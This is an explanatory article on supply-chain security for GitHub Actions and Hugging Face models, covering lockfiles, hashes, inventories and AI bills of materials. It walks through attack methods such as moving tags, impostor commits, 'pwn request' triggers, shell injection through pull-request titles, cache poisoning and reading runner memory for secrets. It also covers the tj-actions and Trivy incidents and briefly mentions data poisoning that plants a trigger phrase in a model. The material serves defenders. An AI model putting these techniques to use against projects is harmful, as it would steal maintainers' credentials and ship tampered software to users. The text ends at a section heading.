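# Pretrained models and GitHub Actions as software dependencies: attacks and verification

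## How models and build actions became software dependencies

A software dependency is code or data that a project needs and someone outside the project wrote. A small web application may list twenty packages but depend on several hundred, because most packages have dependencies of their own. Since the 2000s, developers have downloaded most of this outside code from package registries, chiefly npm for JavaScript and the Python Package Index (PyPI) for Python. Most of the established tools for checking dependencies were developed for such registries.

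More recently, projects have also come to depend on build steps and trained models. GitHub, the largest host of source code, runs a service called GitHub Actions that builds, tests and publishes software automatically, and projects assemble their pipelines partly from steps that strangers wrote. Hugging Face, a company with a public hub for machine-learning models, lets a program download a trained model with one line of Python. In both cases, the project relies on an artefact (any file or set of files that a project fetches or publishes) much as it relies on a package. But projects fetch these artefacts differently from packages, and some protections that package users take for granted came late or are still missing.

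### An ordinary package install

A registry is a server that keeps an index of package names and stores the files of each published version. A project's manifest lists the packages it depends on directly, usually with a range of acceptable versions for each. In npm's notation, `^2.3.0` means any version from 2.3.0 up to, but not including, 3.0.0. During installation, the package manager picks one version from the range, reads that version's own manifest, and repeats the process for everything listed there. A package that is installed only because another package lists it is a transitive dependency.

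With ranges alone, the installed versions depend on the day of the install. A lockfile removes that variation by recording the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency for later installs to use. Nesbitt (2026), in *In Defence of Lockfiles*, gives the example of a server added on Friday to a fleet deployed on Monday. With a lockfile, it gets Monday's versions even if a new release came out on Wednesday. Reviewers can also see every version change as a changed line in the proposed edit. However, security fixes are also delayed until somebody updates the file. Nesbitt, a developer who writes about package managers, was answering a colleague who had wondered whether lockfiles were a bad idea for that reason.

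A version number identifies the release a project wants but does not guarantee that the downloaded file is the expected one, so the lockfile also stores a cryptographic hash of the file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short value, in this case 256 bits. The same file always gives the same value, even a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The package manager records the hash when the project first locks the file. On later installs, it hashes the downloaded file and stops if the result differs from the recorded hash. A match means that the file is, for all practical purposes, the one the project locked. npm records these hashes in its lockfile by default. As Wang (2026) notes in *GitHub Actions Workflow Lockfiles Are Coming*, Python's installer, pip, can check files against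 hashes in a requirements file, provided the project has listed them there.

The npm and PyPI registries do not let an author replace a file already published under a given version. An attacker who takes over an author's account therefore has to publish a new version, and a project with a lockfile will not install it until someone accepts the update.

### From a workflow line to running code

GitHub stores projects in Git, which records the successive states of a folder. Each saved state is a commit, identified by a commit hash, or SHA, that Git computes from the commit's contents and history. The hash is 40 hexadecimal characters long and hard to read, so Git also allows labels. A branch is a label that moves forward with every new commit. A tag, such as `v4`, usually marks a release, but a maintainer can move it to another commit.

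A workflow is a file in a project's repository, written in the plain-text format YAML, that tells GitHub which jobs to run and on which events. The jobs execute on a runner, a machine that either GitHub or the project supplies. Each job consists of steps, and a step can be a command or a call to an action, which is a reusable step kept in its own Git repository:

```yaml
on: push
jobs:
  release:
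    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: owner/action@v4
        with:
          token: ${{ secrets.PUBLISH_TOKEN }}
```

The last line gives the action a secret, which is a credential the project has stored with GitHub, such as a publishing token or cloud key.

When someone pushes new code to this project, GitHub reads the workflow and assigns the job to a runner. Nesbitt found no documentation of what happens next, so he read the runner's source code in December 2025. The runner first deletes any actions left behind by an earlier job. It sends the reference `owner/action@v4` to GitHub's servers, which look up the commit that `v4` points to at that moment and return its hash and the address of an archive. The runner downloads the archive, unpacks it into a folder that bears the commit hash, and reads the action's description file. If the action is composite, meaning that it is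 made up of further steps, the runner fetches every action those steps call in the same way, to a maximum depth of ten. Then it executes the job. In the code that Nesbitt read, the runner never compared an archive with a hash that the project had recorded.

The code that a reviewer approved in March may thus differ from the code that runs in April, even though no file in the project has changed. GitHub (2026) gave this as the reason for its new lockfiles when it opened them to public testing in October. The developer re_taro_ (2026) points out in *GitHub Actions の lockfile と workflow 定義がずれたとき何が起こるのか* that an attacker who hijacks a maintainer's account and moves the tag reaches every repository that refers to it. GitHub's staff confirmed, in a reply that Nesbitt quotes, that re-running a job also fetches whatever the tag points to at that time, so the second attempt at a failed job can run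 different code from the first.

A project can avoid relying on a tag that can move by writing the commit hash into the workflow. *Lock your GitHub Actions* (van Kemenade, 2026) shows a workflow with the tag `actions/checkout@v7.0.1`, then with the forty-character hash and the version in a comment beside it. GitHub (2025) recommends the full hash so that malicious code on a new or updated tag does not enter automatically. But the hash fixes only the action's own repository. If a composite action calls `some-helper@v1`, that inner tag can still move, and the project's files do not mention the helper.

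An action can also access more than most packages can at installation. GitHub creates a temporary access token for each job, and any action in the job can read it, even if the workflow doesn't pass it to the action. In its March 2026 security roadmap, GitHub acknowledged that runners execute untrusted code while handling credentials, and that GitHub-hosted runners don't restrict outgoing connections. A malicious action can therefore steal credentials and send them to an outside server.

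Trusted publishing is the best reason to treat actions as dependencies, even though none of their code need end up in the finished product. It lets PyPI, npm and other registries accept a package straight from a workflow, which proves its identity with a short-lived token, so there is no long-lived password to steal. But Nesbitt argues that it also makes a registry with lockfiles and integrity checks rely on a pipeline that had neither. One bad action in a release workflow can put a bad package on the registry under the project's own name.

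Nesbitt attributes the weakness to the runner's origin in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build service for companies. Customers of that service use tasks from a controlled internal library and have reason to trust them. GitHub then added a public Marketplace, and later composite actions, without reconsidering the runner's trust model.

By the end of 2025, GitHub Actions was running 71 million jobs a day, up from about 23 million in early 2024, according to GitHub in *Let's talk about GitHub Actions*. Public and open-source projects used 11.5 billion minutes of it that year. Willison (2026) quotes GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, as saying that use rose from 1 billion minutes a week in 2025 to 2.1 billion in April 2026, so the daily number of jobs is probably well above 71 million by now. GitHub's Marketplace reached 10,000 actions in October 2021 (GitHub, 2021). That count omits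 many actions, because a workflow can call one from any public repository, listed or not. Koishybayev and colleagues (2022, cited by Nesbitt) analysed more than 200,000 repositories and found that 99.7% ran actions from external developers and 97% ran actions from creators whom GitHub had not verified.

### From a model name to loaded weights

Training a capable model takes expertise and computing power that most projects lack, so they download one that somebody else trained. The OECD's methodological note on *Hugging Face* describes the hub as a central repository for sharing and versioning such models. More than a dozen software libraries can fetch from it, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. With Transformers, the company's own library for Python, the fetch looks like this:

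```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM

model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("owner/model")
```

The text in quotation marks names a model repository, a versioned folder on the hub. The repository contains the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. It also contains a configuration file, usually a tokenizer (which converts text into the numbers the model takes as input), and sometimes program code.

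Model repositories also use Git, so commits, branches and tags work as they do on GitHub. The caller can choose a version of the repository by giving a revision, which is a branch, tag or commit hash. The call above gives none, so the library uses the `main` branch. It first downloads the configuration file from the newest commit on that branch. The configuration names the model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers, and the library finds the matching class in its own code. It then downloads the weights, often in several large files, and caches them locally under the commit hash. Finally, it builds the model and loads the weights into it. On the next run, the library checks whether `main` points to a new commit and, if so, downloads the files that changed. A model name without a revision therefore carries the same risk as a workflow line that ends in `@main`, because the owner can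 change what the project runs without any change to the project's own files.

In the simplest case, loading a model runs only the library's code. But some repositories include their own Python files, and older weight files often use pickle, a format that can run code when a program opens the file.

Developers also cannot review weights the way they can review an action, by reading the differences between two versions. Qwen3.8-27B, a popular language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 28 billion weights, which take up some 56 gigabytes at two bytes each. A reader could learn nothing about the model's behaviour by comparing two such sets of weights by eye.

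Models can also depend on other models. Developers often train a published model further or convert it to a smaller format, then publish the result. More than 170,000 models on the hub derive from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Hugging Face's autumn review. A base model resembles a transitive dependency, but it becomes part of the derived model's weights, so a project's developers can't inspect or replace it separately as they could a nested package. They learn which base model was used only if the publisher says so.

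Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 public models in autumn 2026. The company's spring review reported more than 2 million models and 13 million users for 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). Just 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads, and 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on the company's summer review. An attacker could therefore reach many users through a small number of popular repositories, and a project that picks an obscure model cannot assume that many people have tried it before. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the hub's download records for 851,000 models, describes the platform as central to the distribution of open models for both research and production.

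### Packages, actions and models compared

In December 2025, Nesbitt compared GitHub Actions with npm and four other package managers. The package managers all had lockfiles, fixed transitive dependencies, integrity hashes, a visible dependency tree and a specification of how they choose versions, while Actions had none of these. *Community tools bring lockfile support to github actions* (Nesbitt, 2025) described two stopgaps by outside developers. GitHub then built its own lockfile, which covers actions and their transitive dependencies, and made it generally available on 28 October 2026 (GitHub, 2026). Projects have to opt in, so the December 2025 comparison still holds for workflows that have not adopted the lockfile.

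| | npm | PyPI | GitHub Actions | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may publish? | Anyone with an account; under an existing name, only its maintainers | Anyone with an account; under an existing name, only its maintainers | Anyone with a GitHub account and a public repository | Anyone with an account, under their own or their organisation's name |
| Can a version change after publication? | No | No file can change | A tag or branch can, unless the publisher has made the release immutable; a commit hash cannot | A tag or branch can; a commit hash cannot |
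| Is there a lockfile? | Yes, by default | Optional: hashes in pip's requirements file, or a lockfile from another tool | Optional, since October 2026 | None in the ordinary loading call; the project writes a commit hash into its code |
| Are nested dependencies visible? | Yes | Yes, once the installer has resolved them | In the lockfile; otherwise only to someone who reads each composite action | Only where the publisher names the base model |
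| What runs on installation or loading? | Install scripts, where the package has them and the settings allow them | Nothing from a ready-built package; build code from a source package | The action itself, with the job's credentials in reach | The loading library; also the repository's code or a pickle file's instructions, where the caller permits them |

The top row of the table is nearly the same for all four services. Each is open to strangers, and a name on any of them proves only control of an account. npm and PyPI also have a registry between author and user that keeps fixed copies, whereas an action comes directly from its author's repository. GitHub's Marketplace does not change this, since in Nesbitt's view it is a thin layer over repository search. To list an action there, its author drafts a release, accepts the terms and ticks a box. If the repository disappears, the workflow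 has no second copy to use.

### Four questions about any dependency

A lockfile check, a signature check and a malware scan can all pass, but each result means something different. Considering four questions separately helps in interpreting them.

- Are these the expected bytes? This property is integrity, and a hash can establish it.
- Who published them? Authenticity means that an artefact comes from the party it is said to come from. Digital signatures address it.
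- How were they made? A record of where, from what inputs and by what process an artefact came about is its provenance.
- Are they safe to run? No single check settles this. It takes inspection, testing and limits on what the artefact can reach.

Suppose a team downloads a model that classifies customer reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The hash of the weights matches the one in the team's notes, so the team has the file it expected. But the team copied that hash from the model's own page, which belongs to an impostor whose account name is one letter away from that of a well-known laboratory. Even if the laboratory did publish the file, an intruder may have altered the training script on the laboratory's machines beforehand, so that the model did not come from the process its documentation describes. And even if an accurate record ties the weights to the published script and dataset,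 the model is still unsafe if someone planted reviews in that dataset that teach it to rate any text with a certain phrase as favourable.

*Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) reports that attackers have already exploited some of the risks it describes for open models. These risks include attackers replacing a model with malware, training with a vulnerable version of a framework, and poisoned training data. GitHub says its lockfiles for actions guard against unexpected changes but "don't determine whether a dependency is safe", so a project that locks a malicious action will keep running it. GitHub advises projects to review dependencies before locking them.

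When a hash no longer matches, the cause may be an attack, a damaged download or a maintainer who moved a tag to fix a bug. The team cannot determine which from the hash alone.

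## Listing the actions and models a project depends on

A team can check only the dependencies it knows about, so it first needs an inventory. The lockfile already provides one for packages. Actions and models need a separate search because their names appear in workflow files, program code and settings that the package manager does not read.

In a hypothetical example, a small company runs a web service that sorts photographs of returned goods into damaged and undamaged. The project's lockfile lists 40 PyPI packages, direct and indirect. Its workflows test the code, build a container image (a bundle of a program and everything it needs to run) and publish it. For each dependency, the team records the name, the version given in the project's files, the commit or file hash that version currently refers to, and the file that calls the dependency.

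### Actions and what they bring with them

The search starts in the folder `.github/workflows`. Each `uses:` line there either names outside code or points to a folder in the project. In the invented project, these lines name six different actions.

The same key can call a reusable workflow, which is a complete workflow file that other workflows can run as a job. The called file has its own `uses:` lines, so the team has to open it and list those too. For each composite action, the team opens the description file, `action.yml`, at the version the project uses and looks for further calls. Two of the company's six actions are composite, and together they call three more that don't appear in any of the company's own files. GitHub's new lockfile lists nested actions for projects that have adopted it. The team can also check its list against the job logs, because the runner logs each action it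 downloads.

A workflow job can run inside a container image, start another image as a test database, or call an action packaged as an image. Each image contains its own operating system and packages, so it needs its own entry in the list.

Tools that a job downloads while running are the hardest to find. A command in a workflow may fetch an installer from a website, and an action that sets up a programming language or a scanner often downloads that software. These downloads don't appear in any `uses:` line. To find them, the team has to read the commands and the action's source code, or record which servers the job contacts.

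Many actions are JavaScript programs that depend on packages of their own. *Automation and Reuse Practices in GitHub Actions Workflows* (Onsori Delicheh, Cardoen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found complex chains of these dependencies and widespread vulnerabilities in them. The packages appear in the action's repository, not in the lockfile of the project that uses the action.

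Onsori Delicheh and colleagues also surveyed 419 people who work on workflows. Most rely heavily on other people's actions but seldom use reusable workflows. Many copy and paste from existing workflows, partly to keep more control. A copied command can't change without the project's knowledge, but it also doesn't receive fixes. An inventory won't show where the command came from unless someone left a comment.

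### Models in code, settings and other models

Projects have no standard place for model names, so the team searches for the functions that fetch models, such as `from_pretrained`, `pipeline` and `hf_hub_download`. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied how model names reach these functions in 1,156 Python files. Some developers write the name directly into the call, while others store it in a variable, pass it through their own function, or choose it in an if-statement. A reviewer who finds a loading call therefore has to trace the name back to its origin, which may be a settings file or an environment variable. Keras, TensorFlow and several other frameworks often use the same few Hugging Face download functions internally, which makes the search easier.

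A text search can still miss a model name that the program builds while running. To find such models, the team can start the service on a clean machine, use all its features and check which models are in Hugging Face's local cache. The cache will contain only the models needed in that run, so this check complements the text search.

One loading call may involve several repositories. A language model's tokenizer can come from a different repository than its weights. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves, needs that base model, so the code loads both. A model's own Python code may be in yet another repository. The setting `trust_remote_code=True` is a sign of such code.

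The inventory should also list the earlier models from which a model was made. The invented service loads one model, `parcel-lab/damage-classifier`, which its publisher made by fine-tuning (further training) a general image model on photographs of parcels. Someone else may then publish a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A project that downloads that copy relies on whoever trained the base model, whoever fine-tuned it and whoever quantized it.

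On Hugging Face, publishers can name the parent model in the `base_model` field of the model card, the page that documents a model. The team follows this field from card to card until it reaches one that names no parent. That card may belong to the original model, or its publisher may have left the field empty. The library does not check the field when it loads the weights, so a false entry would cause no error.

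The company's inventory now looks like this:

| Artefacts in the invented project | Where the team found them | Number | In the package lockfile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI packages | Package lockfile | 40 | Yes |
| Actions the workflows name | `uses:` lines | 6 | No |
| Nested actions | Description files of two composite actions | 3 | No |
| Fine-tuned model | A settings file | 1 | No |

The package manifest and lockfile thus leave out ten of the 50 artefacts the project fetches. The base model, which the company never downloads separately, would be an eleventh missing entry.

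### How models with known problems spread

A team without an inventory may not notice that it uses a model a scanner has flagged. In an October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues measured how often flagged models appear in other people's projects. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. The warnings concerned files that can run code when a program loads them, hidden changes to a model's architecture, and unsafe operations while a model runs. The researchers searched GitHub's code for each model's exact name and downloaded every file that contained it. They also used the `base_model` field to find related models, and searched the code of Spaces, the web applications that Hugging Face hosts.

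The researchers found 3,757 of the flagged models (22.1%) in the code of 5,040 GitHub repositories, with 21,313 mentions in all. They also counted 185 software packages published from some of these repositories, mostly container images. Developers had built 419 models on 136 of the flagged ones, and 1,239 Spaces referred to at least one flagged model.

These numbers count mentions, which don't prove that a program loads the model. A scanner's warning doesn't prove that a model is malicious either, since the most frequently mentioned model is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for its own automated tests. But the search could not find names that programs assemble at run time, or any use in private code. The study therefore gives a rough idea of exposure but little evidence of how many projects were harmed.

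A multilingual sentiment classifier from the account lxyuan appears in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces, although Protect AI's scanner flagged its weight file as a code-execution risk. One of the repositories belongs to Activepieces, an automation platform that names the model in a plugin and publishes container images built from the same code. A company that installs one of these images won't find the model's name in its own files. Other developers fine-tuned the classifier into 24 new models, only four of which use safetensors, a format that cannot carry code.

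Nguyen and colleagues then examined 554 places where code loads a flagged model in a way that could trigger the problem, and judged 553 of them unprotected. That count is probably too high for up-to-date systems, because it includes calls to PyTorch's loading function that leave out its safety setting, and PyTorch has turned that setting on by default since version 2.6. They also found that no developer checked a model's hash or origin before loading it in the recurring code patterns they extracted, which doesn't depend on the PyTorch version.

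Tracing a model back to its source code is difficult too, because Hugging Face and GitHub have no standard way to link the two. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), a study of security discussions, searched the documentation of 687,653 models for links to GitHub and found only 8,972 distinct connections. A team that learns which GitHub repository holds its model's source code should therefore record it.

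### What a bill of materials records about a model

A spreadsheet is enough for ten entries, but a bill of materials holds the same information in a format that software can more easily compare with a list of security warnings. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, both now cover models. Ecma International adopted CycloneDX 1.7 as *Standard ECMA-424* in December 2025.

A short CycloneDX entry for the invented model could look as follows, with the hashes cut short:

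```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "group": "parcel-lab",
  "name": "damage-classifier",
  "version": "3f9c...",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "b71e..." }],
  "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } }],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "general-image-model"
    }]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
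      "task": "image-classification",
      "datasets": [{ "ref": "parcel-photos" }]
    }
  }
}
```

The version is the commit hash of the model repository, and the SHA-256 value is the hash of the weight file. The base model goes under `ancestors`, and `parcel-photos` refers to a separate entry for the training data. The official sample in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* also lists performance figures, known limitations, intended users and ethical risks. According to CycloneDX, the format has a property that marks a component as a tokenizer, so a tokenizer from another repository can have its own entry.

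SPDX describes a model as an `AIPackage`. The minimal example from the SPDX AI Working Group gives a sentiment classifier's name, version, purpose, download location, field of use, energy consumption per prediction, a training setting and an accuracy score. To conform to the AI profile, SPDX's set of fields for models, a record must also state exactly one declared licence and exactly one concluded licence for each model, according to SPDX's *AI*. The declared licence is the one the publisher states, and the concluded licence is the one the record's author believes applies after looking into it. The working group's example has neither licence and no file hash, so a team that copies it should add all three.

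A tool can fill in the name, commit, download address and hash automatically, and it can usually read the architecture and number of weights from the model's files. Pitloom, a tool that SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) introduced in October, extracts such details from several model formats and from the build files of Python projects. Anyone with the same files can repeat the extraction and compare the results. But for the ancestors, training data, limitations and intended uses, a tool can only copy what the publisher wrote. In the sample entry, a reader could use the hash to detect a swapped weight file but would have no way to check the statements about the parcel photographs.

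### How much publishers fill in

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much information a tool can gather about a model. Out of 2.9 million models on Hugging Face, they took the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads and ran a generator from OWASP, a software-security foundation, on each. The generator produces a CycloneDX file and scores its completeness out of 100. The average was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7. Twenty of the points came from basic fields that every file contained, such as the format's name and a serial number.

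| Field | Share of the 97,940 files that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with more than placeholder text | 0.2% |

The generator found no statement of intended use for any of the models, although this is a standard part of a model card. It probably missed statements that publishers had written, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction rules may affect the results. The low figures therefore fairly represent what a user gets from this generator, but they may understate what publishers have documented.

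Documentation also varies with the type of model. About 84% of the models in the sample generate text. Among the 1,082 image classifiers, 84% of the files name a dataset, so the invented company is more likely to find one than the overall figure suggests. Models with a research paper also tend to have more complete records, and 65% of them name a dataset, compared with 35% of those without a paper.

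### What guidance and law ask for

In May 2026, the European Commission and the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials (G7, 2026). *AIBOM Fields Explained*, a guide to the document by the software company Redwerk, lists 13 elements for each model, including its name, version, producer, licence, training properties and hash, and ten more for datasets. The guidance is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that parallel duties in the EU's AI Act will be binding once they take effect.

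In July, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its partners in other countries updated their general list for all software, including AI. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) adds hashes and licences for each component. Under it, authors should also mark unknown information explicitly. For the company's model, that means writing "unknown" if the publisher doesn't name the base model's version, so that readers don't mistake the gap for an oversight. The document creates no new legal requirements either.

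The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a software bill of materials in their technical documentation, as CISA notes. Most of the act, including the documentation rules, applies from 11 December 2027, according to *SBOMs Under Pressure* (Trent, 2026). Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026.

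CISA describes a bill of materials as a list of the ingredients that make up software. An action that builds a container image but leaves no code in it is not an ingredient in that sense. A bill of materials that follows this description could omit all nine of the invented project's actions, so the company needs to list them for its own use.

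## How attackers reach workflows through actions, triggers and caches

Suppose one of the nine actions in the invented company's inventory only posts a message to the team's chat when a build finishes. If someone takes over the action author's account and adds hostile code to the action, that code runs on the same machine as the rest of the job, which may include the steps that build and publish the company's product.

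### What a hostile step can reach

A hostile step can most easily take the job's temporary token, whose permissions depend on settings that older projects may never have changed. Houwing (2026) recounts in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* that every workflow originally received a token that could read and write almost everything in the repository. Workflows could also approve pull requests (proposals to merge new commits into a project), and their approval counted as a required review. In February 2023, GitHub made the default token read-only, but only for new organisations and repositories. With a token that can write, a hostile step can push code or publish a release.

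Even if a workflow passes a secret to only one step, other steps in the same job can read it. The program that runs the job, `Runner.Worker`, keeps the job's secrets in memory. On GitHub's Linux runners, any step can act as administrator without a password, so it can search that memory for the format GitHub stores secrets in. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes malware that did this. GitHub masks secrets in job logs, but hostile code can print them in another form, as GitHub's Security Lab warned in 2021.

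A company's own runner may hold more than the job's secrets. The malware that Aqua Security analysed searched more than 50 locations on such machines for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

The job usually also has a copy of the project's source code. A hostile step can alter that copy before a later step compiles it, so that the product contains code that isn't in the repository. In a release workflow, a hostile step can also steal the credentials and signing keys used for publishing. According to *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026), the release workflow for Trivy, a security scanner that attackers hijacked in March 2026, logged in to three container registries and wrote the private key for signing Linux packages to disk unencrypted.

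### Replacing an action that projects already use

An attacker who can write to an action's repository can move its tags to hostile code with one command. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* notes that the release page keeps the same name, date and description. Git also lets the attacker choose the new commit's author and date, so the history can look normal too. According to Proulx, GitHub Archive, a public record of GitHub events that some monitoring tools rely on, doesn't show when someone moves a tag by force. Most users would receive the new code, since 71% of organisations never pin any action to a commit hash, according to Datadog's *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026).

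The attacker usually gets write access by stealing a maintainer's credential. Many automated accounts use a personal access token, which lets a program act as that account and may stay valid for months. If the token covers a whole organisation, an attacker who steals it can change every action the organisation publishes. Trivy's maintainers used such a token in at least 33 workflows.

An impostor commit lets an attacker pass off code as someone else's without access to the original repository. Anyone can fork a repository, which copies it to their own account, and push commits to the fork. GitHub stores the commits of a repository and its forks together. If a workflow names `actions/checkout` followed by the hash of a commit that exists only in a stranger's fork, the runner fetches the stranger's code under the name of GitHub's own action. Houwing reports that the security company Chainguard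 demonstrated this in 2023. To attack a project this way, the attacker still has to get the hash into a workflow or move a tag to the commit. A reviewer may well approve the change because a full hash looks like good practice, but the hash guarantees the code's contents and doesn't show who wrote it.

### Getting a workflow to run a stranger's input

Attackers can also start with a project's own workflow if it processes input that anyone can write. Public projects accept pull requests from anyone, and many test them automatically. For a pull request from a fork, the ordinary trigger, `pull_request`, gives the workflow a read-only token and no secrets. These limits prevented maintainers from automatically labelling or commenting on such pull requests, so in 2020 GitHub added a second trigger, `pull_request_target`. It runs the workflow file from the original repository and gives it access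 to secrets and a token with write permission.

This is safe as long as the workflow only handles information about the pull request, such as its number or labels. But some maintainers use the trigger for ordinary tests. Their workflow downloads and runs the fork's code, which can then use the project's credentials. GitHub's Security Lab described this attack in 2021 and called it a "pwn request". Opening the pull request starts the workflow, so the attacker doesn't need anyone to merge it.

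Even a workflow that never runs the fork's code can be vulnerable if it puts text from a pull request into a command. This step is meant to print a title:

```yaml
- run: echo "Title: ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}"
```

GitHub replaces the expression in braces with the title before the shell (the program that interprets commands) reads the line. If the title contains a quotation mark followed by a semicolon and another command, the shell ends the `echo` command there and executes the rest. Branch names, file names and comments carry the same risk. In *GitHub action security*, Batchelder ran a checking tool on his own workflow and found a branch name in a shell command. The injected command has the same access as the job, so it does the most damage in workflows that hold secrets.

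Datadog found that 38% of organisations have at least one workflow that is open to such injection or uses a trigger dangerously. A vulnerable workflow doesn't necessarily give attackers access to valuable secrets, so the share of organisations they could seriously harm is probably smaller.

An attack can spread through a cache from a harmless-looking workflow to an important one. Workflows cache downloaded packages or compiled files so that later runs start faster. Each cache entry has a key, often computed from the project's lockfile, and a later job that requests that key receives the files. An attacker whose code runs in one workflow can save altered files under the key that the release workflow will request. The release workflow then restores these files and builds them into the product.

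A pull request from a fork normally can't write to the main branch's cache. But workflows with privileged triggers such as `pull_request_target` share that cache, according to GitHub. In 2024, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could poison the main branch's cache even from a workflow with a read-only token and no secrets, Houwing reports. A team that keeps all credentials out of its test workflow may therefore still expose its releases. In December 2024, attackers used a poisoned cache to put a cryptocurrency miner into two releases of Ultralytics, a computer-vision library.

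### tj-actions/changed-files, March 2025

The action `tj-actions/changed-files` lists the files a commit changed, so a workflow can, for example, skip tests when only documentation has changed. More than 23,000 repositories used it in March 2025.

The attack started with another action, `reviewdog/action-setup`, which installs a code-review tool. On 11 March, attackers pointed its `v1` tag at malicious code for about two hours. Houwing thinks this most likely exposed the tj-actions bot's personal access token. Wiz's *How to Harden GitHub Actions* (2026) traces the attack further back, to a vulnerable workflow that leaked access tokens.

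On 14 March, the attackers moved the version tags of `changed-files` to a commit that read the runner's memory and printed the secrets to the job's log, encoded so that GitHub's masking didn't hide them. Anyone can read the logs of a public repository, so the attackers didn't need a server to collect what they stole. GitHub took the action offline the next day, after roughly 22 hours.

The security company Endor Labs counted 218 repositories whose logs exposed secrets, about 1% of those that used the action. Most of these secrets were job tokens, which stop working when the job ends. The share is small because a project lost secrets only if its workflow ran during those hours and had secrets in memory.

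### Trivy, February to March 2026

Trivy searches source code and container images for known vulnerabilities. Its maker, Aqua Security, also publishes `trivy-action`, which runs the scanner in a workflow, and `setup-trivy`, which installs it.

The attackers got in through one of Trivy's own workflows, which used `pull_request_target` and ran code from the pull request. Boost Security, the company Proulx writes for, had identified the vulnerability in November 2025. According to Proulx, an attacker exploited it on 27 February, read the runner's memory and took the personal access token of `aqua-bot`, the account that automates Aqua Security's open-source projects. The next day, an account called hackerbot-claw used the stolen access. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, attributes the theft to that account as well. The token let the attacker make the repository private, delete years of releases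 and publish a suspicious version of Trivy's extension for a code editor.

Aqua Security disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. The replacement took a few days, according to the maintainers' advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026). The maintainers suggest that an attacker with a token that still worked could have stolen the new credentials during that time, which might explain what followed. Proulx, writing on 20 March, considered how the attacker regained access an open question.

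On 19 March, the attacker used `aqua-bot` to move almost every tag of `trivy-action`. For each tag, the attacker took the newest code, replaced one script, and copied the author, date and message of the commit the tag had pointed to before. The forgery left traces, such as commits dated 2021 whose parent was from March 2026. But users had little reason to look for them, because the script stole their credentials and then ran the real scan, with the usual results.

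The attacker also got Aqua Security's pipeline to build a hostile version of the scanner, using two forged commits:

- An impostor commit to `actions/checkout`, the action that copies a project's source code onto the runner, downloaded hostile source files from a web address that differed from Aqua Security's by two swapped letters.
- A commit to Trivy, under the name of a real maintainer, put the impostor's hash into the release workflow. Its message claimed to correct the pinning of `actions/checkout`, and changes to quotation marks throughout the file helped to hide the important edit.

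The attacker then tagged the second commit `v0.69.4`, which started the release. The pipeline compiled the hostile files and published the result through Trivy's usual channels. The package manager Homebrew compiled the same version from the repository's source code and got a clean program, because the hostile files were only on the runner.

The maintainers' advisory gives these periods of exposure:

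| What the attacker changed | Start in March 2026 (UTC) | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|
| 76 of 77 tags of `trivy-action` | 19th, 17:43 | 12 hours |
| All 7 tags of `setup-trivy` | 19th, 17:43 | 4 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.4, as a program and as container images | 19th, 18:22 | 3 hours |
| Trivy container images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 on Docker Hub | 22nd, 15:43 | 10 hours |

Proulx and parts of Aqua Security's own account put the number of moved tags at 75, but CrowdStrike downloaded and scanned all 77 tags and found 76 compromised. The attacker published the last two images with separately stolen Docker Hub credentials, three days after the maintainers thought they had contained the attack.

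Pinning `trivy-action` to a commit hash protected only some users. Versions from before 9 April 2025 called `setup-trivy` by a tag, so a project pinned to one of them got a clean `trivy-action` that then ran the hostile `setup-trivy`.

More than 10,000 workflows referenced `trivy-action`, according to Proulx. It is unclear how many lost secrets, partly because Aqua Security has no full list of Trivy's users. The company told everyone who might have run a malicious version to treat every secret that version could access as stolen. The figures from the criminal case cover a longer series of attacks by a group called TeamPCP. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) reports that Australian police charged two alleged members in August 2026 over attacks that compromised more than 1,000 organisations. *Two Arrested in Australia Over TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks* (Underhill,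 2026) puts the number of credentials allegedly stolen at more than 500,000.

### How the Trivy attack spread to LiteLLM

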